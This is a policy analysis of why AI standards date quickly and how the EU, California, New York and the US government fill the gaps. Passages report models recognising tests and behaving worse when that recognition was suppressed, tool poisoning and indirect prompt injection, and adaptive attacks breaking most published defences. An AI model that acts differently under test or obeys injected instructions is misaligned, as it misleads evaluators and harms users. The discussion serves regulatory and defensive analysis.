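How long a benchmark stays useful depends partly on contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. A contaminated model can score well by reproducing memorized answers. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote a new set of school mathematics problems to match GSM8K, a popular benchmark. Several families of models did noticeably worse on the new problems, while the leading models' scores dropped little.

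SWE-bench Verified is especially vulnerable to memorization because its problems come from public software projects, where the solutions are also public. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, partly because the models it checked could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory. Some of the rise in the table's scores may therefore be due to memorization.

Questions in a standard would be even more exposed, because a committee has to circulate its draft for comment and the published text may stay in force for five years or more. That gives developers plenty of time to train on the questions, on purpose or by accident.

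The robustness draft from ISO recommends keeping test data independent in meaning from training data as far as practical. The bank could check this for its own classifier, but not for the agent, because it can't see the model developer's training data.

Secret questions would help, but they make it harder for others to repeat a test. The Commission's checklist calls for reproducible tests, and CEN-CENELEC's draft requires that anyone be able to reproduce the calculation of each measure. A standard could set out the procedure and scoring rules and leave laboratories to write new questions for each round. Two laboratories might then use questions of different difficulty, so they would have to calibrate their sets against each other.

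#### Models that recognise a test

Test standards generally assume that a product behaves the same in the laboratory as in use. That was a safe assumption for the bank's classifier, which can't tell a test from real use. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave several models transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92.

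A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it affects the model's behavior, and there is some evidence that it does. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes remarked that it was probably in a test. When researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to this suspicion, the model behaved worse in some of the tests. Models can also mistake real systems for simulated ones, as Claude models did with real companies' systems in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests.

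Carmakers have shown how a product can defeat a standard test. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced exhaust gases only during them. From 2017 the EU also required tests on the road. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but an AI model can learn, without anyone intending it, to behave differently when tested, so looking for a hidden instruction in the code wouldn't help.

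The AI equivalent of a road test is to compare logs of the agent's real work with its behaviour in the laboratory. Similarly, the robustness draft already requires organisations to regularly collect data from a network's actual use and check it against the same limits as before. The bank could apply that rule to its agent even though it can't apply most of the draft's statistical measures.

### Compute thresholds

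Lawmakers have also used numerical thresholds to decide which models need stricter rules. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, defines a frontier model as one whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 operations. President Biden used the same threshold in a 2023 executive order, since revoked.

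Both laws use computing power as a stand-in for capability, because more of it usually makes a model stronger and developers can estimate the amount before training starts. Benchmark results come only after training, and companies can dispute them. A high threshold also spares small developers, who can't afford such large training runs.

The clearest evidence against the threshold in California's SB 53 is Kaplan's statement that most Claude models released in 2026 stayed below it, including some that advanced the frontier. The law's definition therefore leaves out some models that were the strongest available at release. Anthropic may still be covered, since part of SB 53 applies to any developer that has trained one model above the threshold, but a company could build a leading model without ever crossing it.

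According to Kaplan, public estimates of training compute tend to be too high. Only the developer knows the true figure, so officials and researchers who rely on these estimates may believe a model is above the threshold when it isn't.

Kaplan's statement is less informative about the EU's threshold, which is a tenth of California's. A model that took 5 × 10^25 operations to train would count as posing a systemic risk in the EU but would not be a frontier model in California.

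The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations is going out of date too. By an outside estimate, algorithms become about six times as efficient every year, so a capability that needs 10^26 operations today would need only 10^25 in about 15 months. By the same estimate, developers could now match a 10^25 model from December 2023, when negotiators agreed the Act, with about 5 × 10^22 operations. The estimate is a rough average over several kinds of progress, but even if the true rate were half as high, a model trained with 10^25 operations would be much stronger now than in 2023.

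#### Changing the numbers

The AI Act's threshold is still 10^25, but the Commission can change it through a delegated act, a legal act that supplements or amends minor parts of a law. The Act requires it to do so when necessary, for example because of better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The European Parliament and the member states then have three months to object, which they can extend by three more. The Commission can also classify a single model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, based on other criteria such as benchmark results and the number of users.

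California's Department of Technology must review the definition every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but it can only recommend changes, and the legislature has to amend the law to adopt them. The threshold is still 10^26, and the state has no procedure for adding individual models below it.

The Commission has more freedom to change a lower number, 10^23, which it uses in its 2025 guidelines as an indication that a model is general-purpose. It can rewrite the guidelines without asking Parliament, but they don't bind the courts.

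These procedures are all faster than revising an ISO standard. The harder problem is deciding whether to raise or lower the threshold. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so as those improve, the threshold could reasonably rise. But a model that could help someone make a biological weapon doesn't become safer because a stronger one exists. To keep covering models that pose the same danger, the Commission would have to lower the threshold by a factor of about six every year, and within a few years it would cover models that small companies and universities train.

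### Lists of known attacks

The Act also lists attacks, and the list grew while lawmakers were discussing it. The Commission's 2021 proposal listed data poisoning (tampering with training data), adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a model fail) and model flaws. The final Act added model poisoning (tampering with components that a developer reuses) and attacks on confidentiality. It doesn't list prompt injection, in which an attacker gives a language model instructions it shouldn't follow. That term dates from September 2022, 17 months after the proposal.

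The cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, has to turn this list into requirements. Its enquiry opened on 7 May 2026, more than eight months later than an older iTeh Standards schedule had listed. Most of the delay came after the Commission's early check, which led to the rewrite. ETUC's account doesn't explain the Commission's objections, so there is no evidence that outdated attacks caused the rewrite. But the delay left more time for new attacks to appear.

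One example is tool poisoning, which the security company Invariant Labs described in April 2025. An attacker hides instructions in the description of a tool that an agent can use, and the agent reads them when it looks up what the tool does. The attack became practical only after developers began connecting agents to outside tools through shared protocols such as the Model Context Protocol, which was less than five months old at the time.

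The rewritten draft, available from iTeh Standards, is fairly resistant to going out of date because it defines attacks by how they work. It defines indirect prompt injection as embedding instructions in data that an AI system later processes as input, which covers both a poisoned tool description and the instruction hidden in an applicant's payslip.

Its definition of an adversarial example has aged worse. It refers to a "small perturbation" of a normal input, such as an artificial noise pattern that misleads an image classifier. The sentence in the payslip is not a small change or a noise pattern, and a person who saw it would understand it.

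The draft also gives more space to the attacks on the Act's list. It has separate sections on how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each of the five types the Act names, about 11 pages in all. Threats to generative AI, including language models, share one section of about a page. The bank would get much less guidance for its agent, which strangers can address in plain language, than for its old classifier.

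Defences also go out of date. In October 2025 a group that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety training. The group adapted its attacks to each defence and got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the developers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. If a standard had required one of these defences, companies would have had to keep using it after attackers learned to get past it.

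The draft allows for such changes. If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, a provider can use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. A provider could also use this rule to avoid an expensive defence that works. The draft's clauses on red-team testing and acceptance criteria could limit this if auditors check the results as well as the justification.

### Pointing to a separate list

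A committee could leave content that goes out of date quickly out of the standard. The standard would state the property a system must have and the evidence a provider must show, and refer to a list of tests that someone else keeps up to date. For the bank's agent, the property might be that instructions in an applicant's documents never cause it to take an action the bank hasn't authorised. The evidence might be results no more than six months old from the current edition of the list, and an attempt by skilled testers to adapt the attacks.

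The ordinary rules for standards already allow requirements to be updated without revising the standard's text. An undated reference to another document always points to its latest edition, including any amendments, while a dated reference, as in ISO/IEC 42001, fixes the edition. The robustness draft uses dated references. The cybersecurity draft has no binding references of either kind, so the committee can update its requirements only by revising the text.

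Revising a list inside a standard also reopens it to comments. ETUC reports that the enquiry on EN 18286 drew 1,288 comments and that the draft didn't win enough votes at that stage. Companies and governments would probably submit even more comments on a list of tests that could keep a product off the market.

Keeping content that goes out of date in a separate list has worked in cryptography. The US government's standard for cryptographic modules, FIPS 140-3, relies on an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790, for its general requirements. NIST keeps the list of approved algorithms in separate publications, which it can change without reopening either standard.

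#### Who keeps the list

NIST has a budget, specialist staff and a legal mandate for this work, and AI security has no body quite like it. In 2023 OWASP, a software security nonprofit, published a list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. It followed this with a new edition for 2025 and a separate list for agents in December 2025, all while JTC 21 was still preparing its cybersecurity draft for enquiry. But OWASP relies largely on volunteers, and nobody has tasked it with deciding what companies must test.

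Even an established list can stop being maintained. In April 2025, the US government's contract for running CVE, the worldwide catalogue of software vulnerabilities, came within a day of expiring before the government extended it. If the contract had expired, a standard that depended on CVE could have left companies complying with a list that nobody was updating.

The people who know most about new attacks tend to work for AI developers and security companies. Developers might prefer tests their own models already pass, and security companies might prefer tests they sell. A committee with balanced membership would reduce this problem but would probably update the list more slowly.

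#### Legal effect

If a cited standard referred to an undated list, whoever maintained the list could change, without any check by the Commission, what companies must do to earn the presumption of conformity. An authority or a court might well refuse to accept that. With a dated list the legal position is clear, but each update needs a new assessment and citation, so the list goes out of date almost as fast as it would inside the standard.

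JTC 21's risk checklist has no legal effect, which avoids the problem but also means the committee can't oblige anyone to use the latest version.

Companies also need time to adjust. The bank's agent could pass every test in January and fail in June without having changed, because the list now included a new attack. Counting only the edition in force on the day of assessment would protect the bank, but its customers would depend on an agent that nobody had tested against the new attack. The bank might run the old tests for the authority and the new ones for its own protection.

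## How the European Union has covered the missing standards

The Official Journal listed no harmonised standards for high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, the day the AI Act's rules for those systems were due to start. A separate list of tests would not have helped, because there was no standard to refer to it. The EU covered the gap by postponing the rules, backing a code of practice for general-purpose models and issuing guidelines on parts of the Act. The Commission can also adopt common specifications but has kept that power as a fallback.

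### Postponing the high-risk rules

The European Commission proposed amending the AI Act in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* on 19 November 2025, less than three months after CEN and CENELEC missed their second deadline. The Commission wanted to give companies more time because standards, guidance and compliance tools were missing and member states had been slow to name the authorities that would enforce the rules.

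Under the proposal, the Commission would decide whether companies had adequate support, which could mean harmonised standards, common specifications or the Commission's own guidelines. The rules for uses such as hiring and credit scoring would apply six months after that decision, and the rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and toys would apply 12 months after it. If the Commission made no decision, the two sets of rules would apply from 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

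Tying the dates to standards would probably have changed little. If the Commission had waited for the logging standard, forecast for 30 May 2027, and made its decision the same day, the rules for hiring software would have started on 30 November 2027, two days before the final date. The Commission could have started them much earlier only by accepting guidelines in place of standards, with six months' notice for companies. Two days after the proposal, SCL, a British technology-law society, warned in *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus* (2025) that uncertain timing could make the rules more complex.

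*Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), written for the European Parliament's research service, follows the negotiations. The Council, which represents the member states, backed fixed dates on 13 March 2026. Two parliamentary committees took the same position five days later, by 101 votes to 9 with 8 abstentions. The final text, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, kept only the two latest dates in the proposal and dropped the Commission's decision. It delayed the rules for hiring and credit scoring by 16 months and those for AI in products by 12.

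Negotiators reached a deal on the regulation on 7 May 2026, according to Niestadt. Parliament approved it on 16 June, the date on the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Council approved it on 29 June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database, records 8 July as the date of signature. A European Parliament research note gives 29 May as the date of adoption, which is too early.

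The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. Companies had known the likely outcome since May, but careful ones would still have had to prepare for the August deadline in case the vote failed.

### The arguments over delay

Supporters of the delay argued that companies can't comply efficiently without standards, because a company that built its procedures on its own reading of the Act might have to rebuild them when the standards came out. The Commission estimated that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million, according to Niestadt's briefing. Connect Europe and GSMA, which represent telecoms companies, wanted the rules to start a full year after the standards were in place. The firms that Kilian and colleagues studied also said they needed a year.

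Businesses wanted different kinds of delay. SMEunited, which represents small companies, wanted the dates to depend on standards and guidance. CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, asked for the fixed dates that lawmakers eventually chose. Large companies may care more about knowing the date, since they have the resources to start work before a standard is final.

The consumer organisation BEUC and Corporate Europe Observatory both objected to the delay. If ranking software wrongly rejects an applicant in early 2027, discrimination and data-protection law will still apply, but the AI Act will not have required the supplier to test or document the system. Niestadt also notes that the Commission carried out no separate impact assessment because it considered the changes technical. That reason is hard to accept for the change of dates, because the EU's own guidance calls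 for an assessment when there are alternative policy options, and lawmakers then chose a different option from the Commission's.

*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) criticises the regulation from the opposite direction. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and argues that the EU only bought itself time without fixing this problem.

The postponement gives companies the year they need to adopt EN 18286, but probably not enough time to adopt the standards that are still unfinished, so the EU could face the same pressure to postpone again in 2027.

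A delay also leaves more systems permanently outside the rules. Under the EU regulation, a high-risk system that is on the market before the rules start has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Selling a single unit before that date is enough to exempt later units of the same model. (Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030.) A bank that introduced its lending classifier in 2022 could therefore keep using it after December 2027 without meeting the high-risk rules. For products built on frontier models, the exemption may not last long, since suppliers often replace the models. But the regulation doesn't specify whether a new model counts as a significant change of design.

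Fixed dates have one advantage over the Commission's proposal. Some of the companies that write the standards will also have to follow the rules, and under the proposal they could have delayed their own obligations, up to the final dates, by working slowly. With fixed dates, they gain nothing by being slow unless lawmakers postpone the rules again.

The regulation also now requires the Commission to ask the standards bodies for documents that help companies comply with the AI Act and product-safety laws together, although JTC 21 is already short of people who can draft. Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it follows harmonised standards. A toymaker whose product contains high-risk AI can use that option only if it also follows standards or common specifications covering all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Until those exist, it must pay for an outside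 assessor.

### How the code of practice came about

No standard supported the Act's duties for general-purpose models when they started on 2 August 2025, a year before the high-risk rules were due. Lawmakers had planned for this in the Act, which asks the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, to encourage codes of practice, due by 2 May 2025.

Thirteen independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, chaired the work and wrote the text. About 1,000 participants from AI companies, universities, civil society and other groups commented on the drafts.

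| Date | Step | Days since the first meeting |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2024 | First meeting of all participants | 0 |
| 14 November 2024 | First draft | 45 |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft | 80 |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft | 162 |
| 2 May 2025 | Deadline in the Act | 214 |
| 10 July 2025 | Final code | 283 |
| 1 August 2025 | Commission and member states confirm that the code is adequate | 305 |

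The experts finished the code ten weeks late, but in less than a third of the 892 days that EN 18286 took just to reach its enquiry. They published it 23 days before the duties applied, which left companies little time to change anything.

Model developers also had access that others lacked, since the experts held separate workshops with them. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained in April 2025 that this gave large companies too much influence. The workshops probably made the text more practical, but participants who only sent in comments couldn't see what the developers had asked for.

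### What the signatories promise

The code has three chapters. Those on transparency and copyright are for providers of general-purpose models. The chapter on safety and security, which contains ten commitments, is only for providers of models that pose a systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk above the threshold of 10^25 operations.

A signatory first writes a safety and security framework that sets out how it will assess and limit risks. For each model, it then identifies the risks, analyses them, and decides whether they are acceptable before going ahead. It must always consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also protect the model from theft.

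The signatory sends the AI Office a report on each model at release. For its most capable models, it must update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions. It must also report serious incidents, within two days if a model is involved in seriously disrupting critical infrastructure and within 15 days for some other kinds of harm.

These deadlines are specific, but much of the rest of the code lets companies choose their own methods. Signatories set their own criteria for acceptable risk and choose their own evaluations, which must be state of the art. In this respect the code resembles the risk-management draft from CEN and CENELEC.

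By August 2025 about two dozen companies had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. No large Chinese developer was on the first list. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties but must show the Commission some other adequate way of meeting them.

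### Why the code gives no presumption of conformity

Under the Act, a provider can rely on the code to show compliance until a harmonised standard is available. This is weaker than a presumption of conformity, because the AI Office doesn't have to overturn a presumption before concluding that a company following the code hasn't met its duties.

The code does not have the same force as a harmonised standard because it went through none of the national votes that such a standard needs. Giving it the same force would have let thirteen experts and the Commission write something close to law.

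The 2026 amendments removed the Commission's power to make a code valid throughout the EU by approving it in an implementing act, a binding measure that puts a law into practice. The reason given was that codes have limited legal effect and give no presumption of conformity. The Commission now only has to publish its assessment of whether a code is adequate.

Signing the code of practice still has practical benefits. The Commission has said that it will focus on whether signatories keep their commitments, and the Act requires it to take those commitments into account when it sets a fine. A signatory can expect fewer basic questions but has no guarantee of a favourable outcome.

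### Interpreting and updating the code

The AI Office is supposed to encourage reviews of the code, especially as standards emerge, but the Act sets no interval for these reviews. A full revision would need new drafts, more comments and another assessment. The Commission can also explain the existing text, which is quicker.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, covers the eighth commitment in the safety chapter, which concerns who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. Signatories must assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the system works. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture.

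The report interprets each measure by its wording, legal context and purpose, and compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries. It suggests priorities and gives a detailed checklist for assigning the four responsibilities, which it finds most in need of clarification. A developer could use the checklist to see, for example, whether the same manager both owns a risk and provides assurance about it.

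This help came more than 15 months after the code and almost three months after the AI Office could start enforcing the rules. Until then, signatories had to organise themselves according to their own reading of the code. But the code did not have to change, and a report like this needs no vote.

### What the AI Office can enforce

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce the duties for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and require the provider to reduce a risk or take the model off the market. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

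The 2026 regulation also put the AI Office in charge of many AI systems provided by the developer of the underlying model or by another company in its corporate group. If a model developer sells its own software for ranking job applicants, the AI Office supervises both the model and the software. If another company builds the software on that model, a national authority supervises the software. National authorities can also keep supervising banks' systems and systems for policing, border control and the courts.

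For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can inspect premises and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover. In its proposal, the Commission estimated that the extra work would take 53 full-time staff, 15 of whom it could move from other jobs. The final regulation calls for adequate resources but leaves the amount to the budget process.

### No request for a standard on general-purpose models

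By October 2026 the Commission still had not requested a harmonised standard on general-purpose models. Instead, it pointed providers to the code as a practical tool comparable to a standard. There are good reasons to wait, since CEN and CENELEC had too few people to finish the standards already requested, and methods for testing frontier models are still changing.

Waiting also delays the presumption of conformity that providers could get from a standard. At the pace of EN 18286, a standard that the Commission requested in December 2026 would take effect in May 2030. The Commission also can't write common specifications for these models until it requests a standard.

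### Commission guidelines

Guidelines explain how the Commission interprets the Act. They are quicker to change than a law or a standard, but they do not bind national courts or the EU's Court of Justice. The Commission published guidelines on prohibited AI practices in February 2025, two days after the bans took effect, and on general-purpose models in July 2025, about two weeks before the duties for those models took effect.

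The Commission did worse on high-risk systems. The Act required it to issue guidelines by 2 February 2026 on which systems count as high-risk, with practical examples, and it missed that deadline. Companies need these guidelines before they need any standard. The Act exempts some software that only does a narrow procedural task, so a program that puts CVs into a standard format may not be high-risk even though one that ranks applicants is. A supplier that misclassifies its system may spend a year adopting standards it doesn't need, or ignore standards that apply to it.

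The 2026 regulation postponed the high-risk rules but not the duty to write these guidelines. It also set new deadlines for the Commission to issue guidelines on how the Act fits with product-safety laws (1 August 2027) and on how to monitor systems after sale (2 September 2027). The second deadline is only three months before the rules for hiring software apply.

The November 2025 proposal listed a dozen sets of guidelines in preparation. One will cover substantial modification and could settle whether a company needs a new assessment each time it replaces a model. For a bank whose lending agent runs on a frontier model, that guidance may matter more than any of the technical standards.

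In the consultation before the proposal, small companies asked for more guidance and support tools rather than changes to the law. But Bertin Martens of the think tank Bruegel argues that writing guidelines takes too long and favours established companies. Large companies can follow every consultation and pay lawyers to comment, and the Commission has no national votes to balance their influence. The 2026 regulation requires the Commission to involve the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states, and to give particular attention to small businesses.

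### Common specifications

Article 41 of the AI Act lets the European Commission adopt common specifications, which give a presumption of conformity just as harmonised standards do. The Commission's guidance calls the presumption "unique to harmonised standards", which is true only in comparison with codes of practice.

The Commission can adopt common specifications only if two conditions are met. First, it must have requested a harmonised standard, and one of four things must have gone wrong: no standards body accepted the request, the standard missed its deadline, it didn't adequately address fundamental rights, or it didn't match the request. Second, the Official Journal must not list a harmonised standard covering the same requirement, and no such listing can be expected within a reasonable period.

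For high-risk systems, the missed deadline of August 2025 meets the first condition. The second is open to argument, because the logging standard may appear in mid-2027 and the Commission could decide either way on whether that is a reasonable period. EN 18286, the quality management standard, doesn't affect the question, because common specifications for high-risk systems can cover requirements such as risk management, logging and accuracy, but not quality management.

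Before drafting a common specification, the Commission must inform a committee on standardisation that it considers the conditions for one met. It must also consult an advisory forum of companies, civil society and academics, and member states vote on the result. A company that doesn't follow the specification must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent, which puts more pressure on companies than a voluntary standard does. If the Official Journal later lists a harmonised standard on the same subject, the Commission must repeal the specification.

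The Commission told the European Ombudsman that it had no plans for common specifications, but the 2026 regulation gives their delay as one reason for postponing the rules. The regulation left Article 41 unchanged, so the Commission can still adopt them.

The Commission may be right to hesitate. To write common specifications, it would need the same scarce experts who are drafting the standards, and its text might be obsolete as soon as the standards were ready. Common specifications can also be slow. The EU's 2017 law on medical devices called for them for products such as coloured contact lenses, and the Commission adopted them in December 2022, more than five years later. So far, they may have been most useful as a threat that encourages the standards bodies to finish.

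### How the four compare

| Instrument | Trigger | Who writes it | Time taken | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postponement | Missing standards, guidance and national authorities | Commission proposes, Parliament and Council decide | 8 months from proposal to effect | Binding |
| Code of practice | Duties for general-purpose models, with no standard | Independent experts, with about 1,000 participants | 9 months from first meeting to publication | Voluntary, can help show compliance |
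| Guidelines | Unclear parts of the Act | Commission | Varies, and those on high-risk classification missed an 18-month deadline | Don't bind the courts |
| Common specifications | A requested standard is late, refused or inadequate | Commission, with a vote by member states | None adopted by July 2026 | Presumption of conformity |

Postponement was the fastest option and has the strongest democratic backing, since elected representatives voted on it. It gives companies certainty about when the rules start but not about how to comply. Common specifications would make compliance clearest, and member states would share responsibility for them, but consumer groups and small companies would have less say than in a standards committee.

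Many more people took part in the code of practice than in a typical standards working group, but they had no vote, and a thousand participants can't hold thirteen drafters to account the way national standards bodies can with a committee. The guidelines have the narrowest authorship. Companies can use both documents to judge how the Commission is likely to act. For many that is enough, because the Commission is the first authority that a developer of general-purpose models has to convince.

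### Why the code has kept pace

The code appeared quickly because the experts could settle a dispute by choosing a wording, whereas JTC 21's working group on risk management had to deal with more than 400 requests to reconsider its text. The experts also had an easier task because the safety chapter applies to a small number of companies, several of which had already published frameworks of their own. The experts could therefore build on existing practice, as ETSI did with the UK's security code.

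The code is still usable because it requires signatories to use state-of-the-art evaluations without naming any. If the experts had named SWE-bench Verified, the code would have relied on a test that OpenAI abandoned seven months after the code's publication. Fast drafting would not have kept the code current. Frontier models' time horizon grew about 17-fold in little more than a year after publication, so even a new edition every nine months would have lagged behind.

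EN 18286 helps to separate the two explanations because it also leaves technical methods to the provider, yet its working group needed almost 29 months from the Commission's request to agree on a draft. Open wording therefore doesn't make drafting fast, but it does help a text still apply when new models appear. Two documents on different subjects are limited evidence, but a standards committee could probably copy the code's wording more easily than its procedure, because copying the procedure would mean giving up consensus.

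The open wording also leaves each developer to decide, for example, how much help a model may give someone trying to make a biological weapon. The AI Office can challenge that limit, but it needs its own view of what is acceptable and staff who can test the newest models as well as the developers can.

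## How governments outside the European Union have covered the missing standards

Governments outside the EU have also mostly acted without waiting for standards bodies. California and New York require developers of frontier models to publish their own safety rules and follow them. The US and UK governments test models directly. China's government directs the writing of standards and can bring one into force within a year of publishing the draft.

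### Company frameworks that the law makes binding

Several developers had published safety frameworks before any law required it. These frameworks set out which dangerous capabilities a company will look for in its models and what it will do if it finds them. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in late September 2025, made this practice a legal requirement. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the law as filling a void left by Congress.

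The law creates four main duties, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Developers must publish a framework, publish a report on each new model, report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency office and protect employees who raise concerns. Only "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model above the 10^26 threshold, must publish the framework.

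The framework covers catastrophic risks, meaning events that could cause more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. A company must explain how it identifies and reduces these risks, who inside the company is responsible, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The framework must also cover models that the company uses only internally.

The law penalises a company for breaking the risk limits it sets for itself, but imposes none of its own. For example, a developer might promise in its framework not to release a model that can help someone make a nerve agent until certain safeguards are in place. If it releases the model without them, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million.

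#### What the law does with standards

The California Legislature's *SB 53* requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer approaches incorporating "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". Because this is only a duty to describe, a developer could probably comply by explaining why it uses hardly any standards. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says that frameworks must show alignment with national and international standards, but the legislature's summary doesn't support so strong a reading.

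In California, each developer therefore decides how much weight to give ISO/IEC 42001. The law names no standard or edition, so its reference to standards can't go out of date, but a court also can't use that reference to judge whether a developer has done enough.

The law doesn't define "industry-consensus best practices". In a standards body, consensus includes trying to resolve the objections of consumer groups, trade unions and other countries. Under this law, agreement among a few AI companies might be enough.

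#### When a developer rewrites its own rules

A large developer must review its framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it does not need approval from anyone outside the company.

Companies can change their frameworks quickly. On 14 May 2025, before the law applied, Anthropic published a new version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, 44 days after the previous one. Under the new version, the next level of security no longer had to protect models against some insiders with advanced access to Anthropic's systems. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that level.

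The change may have been sensible, since few companies could stop an expert insider from stealing a model. But if SB 53 had been in force, it would have allowed Anthropic to publish its justification three weeks after the model went on sale. Google DeepMind took longer to revise its own framework that year. Its third version, which added harmful manipulation to the risks covered, came out in September, 230 days after the second. Both companies revised their frameworks far faster than ISO or IEEE has revised any standard.

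#### New York's version

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Amendments signed in March 2026 brought the act closer to California's law, and it will apply from 1 January 2027.

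The amended act uses the same $500 million revenue threshold as California. The amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

Developers must report incidents within 72 hours in New York and within 15 days in California, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* by Pozza, Scott and White. An international standard on incident reports could have given both states one deadline.

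New York is also setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write rules for developers. The office can accept federal laws or guidance in place of the state's own incident-reporting requirements, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*. Its rules could supply the detail that Hochul found lacking in the original bill, and it would not need consensus to write them.

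Anyone can read the published frameworks, but companies may black out trade secrets and anything that affects cybersecurity or national security. Readers also can't repeat the tests behind a company's conclusions. They depend on the attorney general, or on an employee who speaks up, to find out whether the company did what it promised.

### Testing before release in the United States

The federal government instead tests models itself. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave several agencies 60 days to agree on a voluntary framework with AI developers.

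Under the order, the government uses classified benchmarks to measure how good a model is at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the score above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which the government helps to select. The public release may come later still.

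An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days for review, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm. The three leading developers have released a new model about every 27 days since late 2025, and at that rate a 90-day review would often have ended after a company's next model was ready.

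The agencies finished the framework on 3 August, two days after the deadline. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House didn't release the document, the measures it uses or the date companies would start using it. Only the participating companies, which include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, can see the details, according to the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*.

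In September, the Trump administration reached an agreement with the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project in a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The administration later declined to produce key documents anyway, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The order tells agencies to "develop and maintain" the benchmarks but sets no schedule for updating them. The NSA could change them overnight, which no standards body can do, but outsiders can't tell whether it has changed them or is still using tests that models have outgrown.

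The review does not cover two kinds of model. The first is models that anyone can download, which the framework leaves out, according to *Coleman's AI Policy Update* (Coleman, 2026). Testing before release matters most for these models, because a developer can't withdraw them once people have copies. The second is models that a company does not plan to release. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, warns that developers keep their best models in-house. California's law does cover internal use, but only through the company's own description of it.

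### The export controls of June 2026

The government had intervened before its framework existed. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the public version of its Mythos 5 model, the Commerce Department applied export controls to both models. Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether a perceived weakness in the model's safeguards was serious, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI.

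The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but in practice everyone lost access. According to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), the shutdown lasted 19 days. Universities, health systems and banks that had built products on the models lost them without warning.

Two weeks after the Commerce Department's decision, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI said it didn't think such a process should become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July.

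Neither the criteria nor the procedure for getting a model back was published in this case, whereas a European company would at least have known which clause it had failed.

### The American and British testing institutes

The US Commerce Department has had a specialist body for testing AI since 2023. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until recently and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It evaluates models for safety and capabilities and has a role in the pre-release framework, though the NSA decides which models the framework covers.

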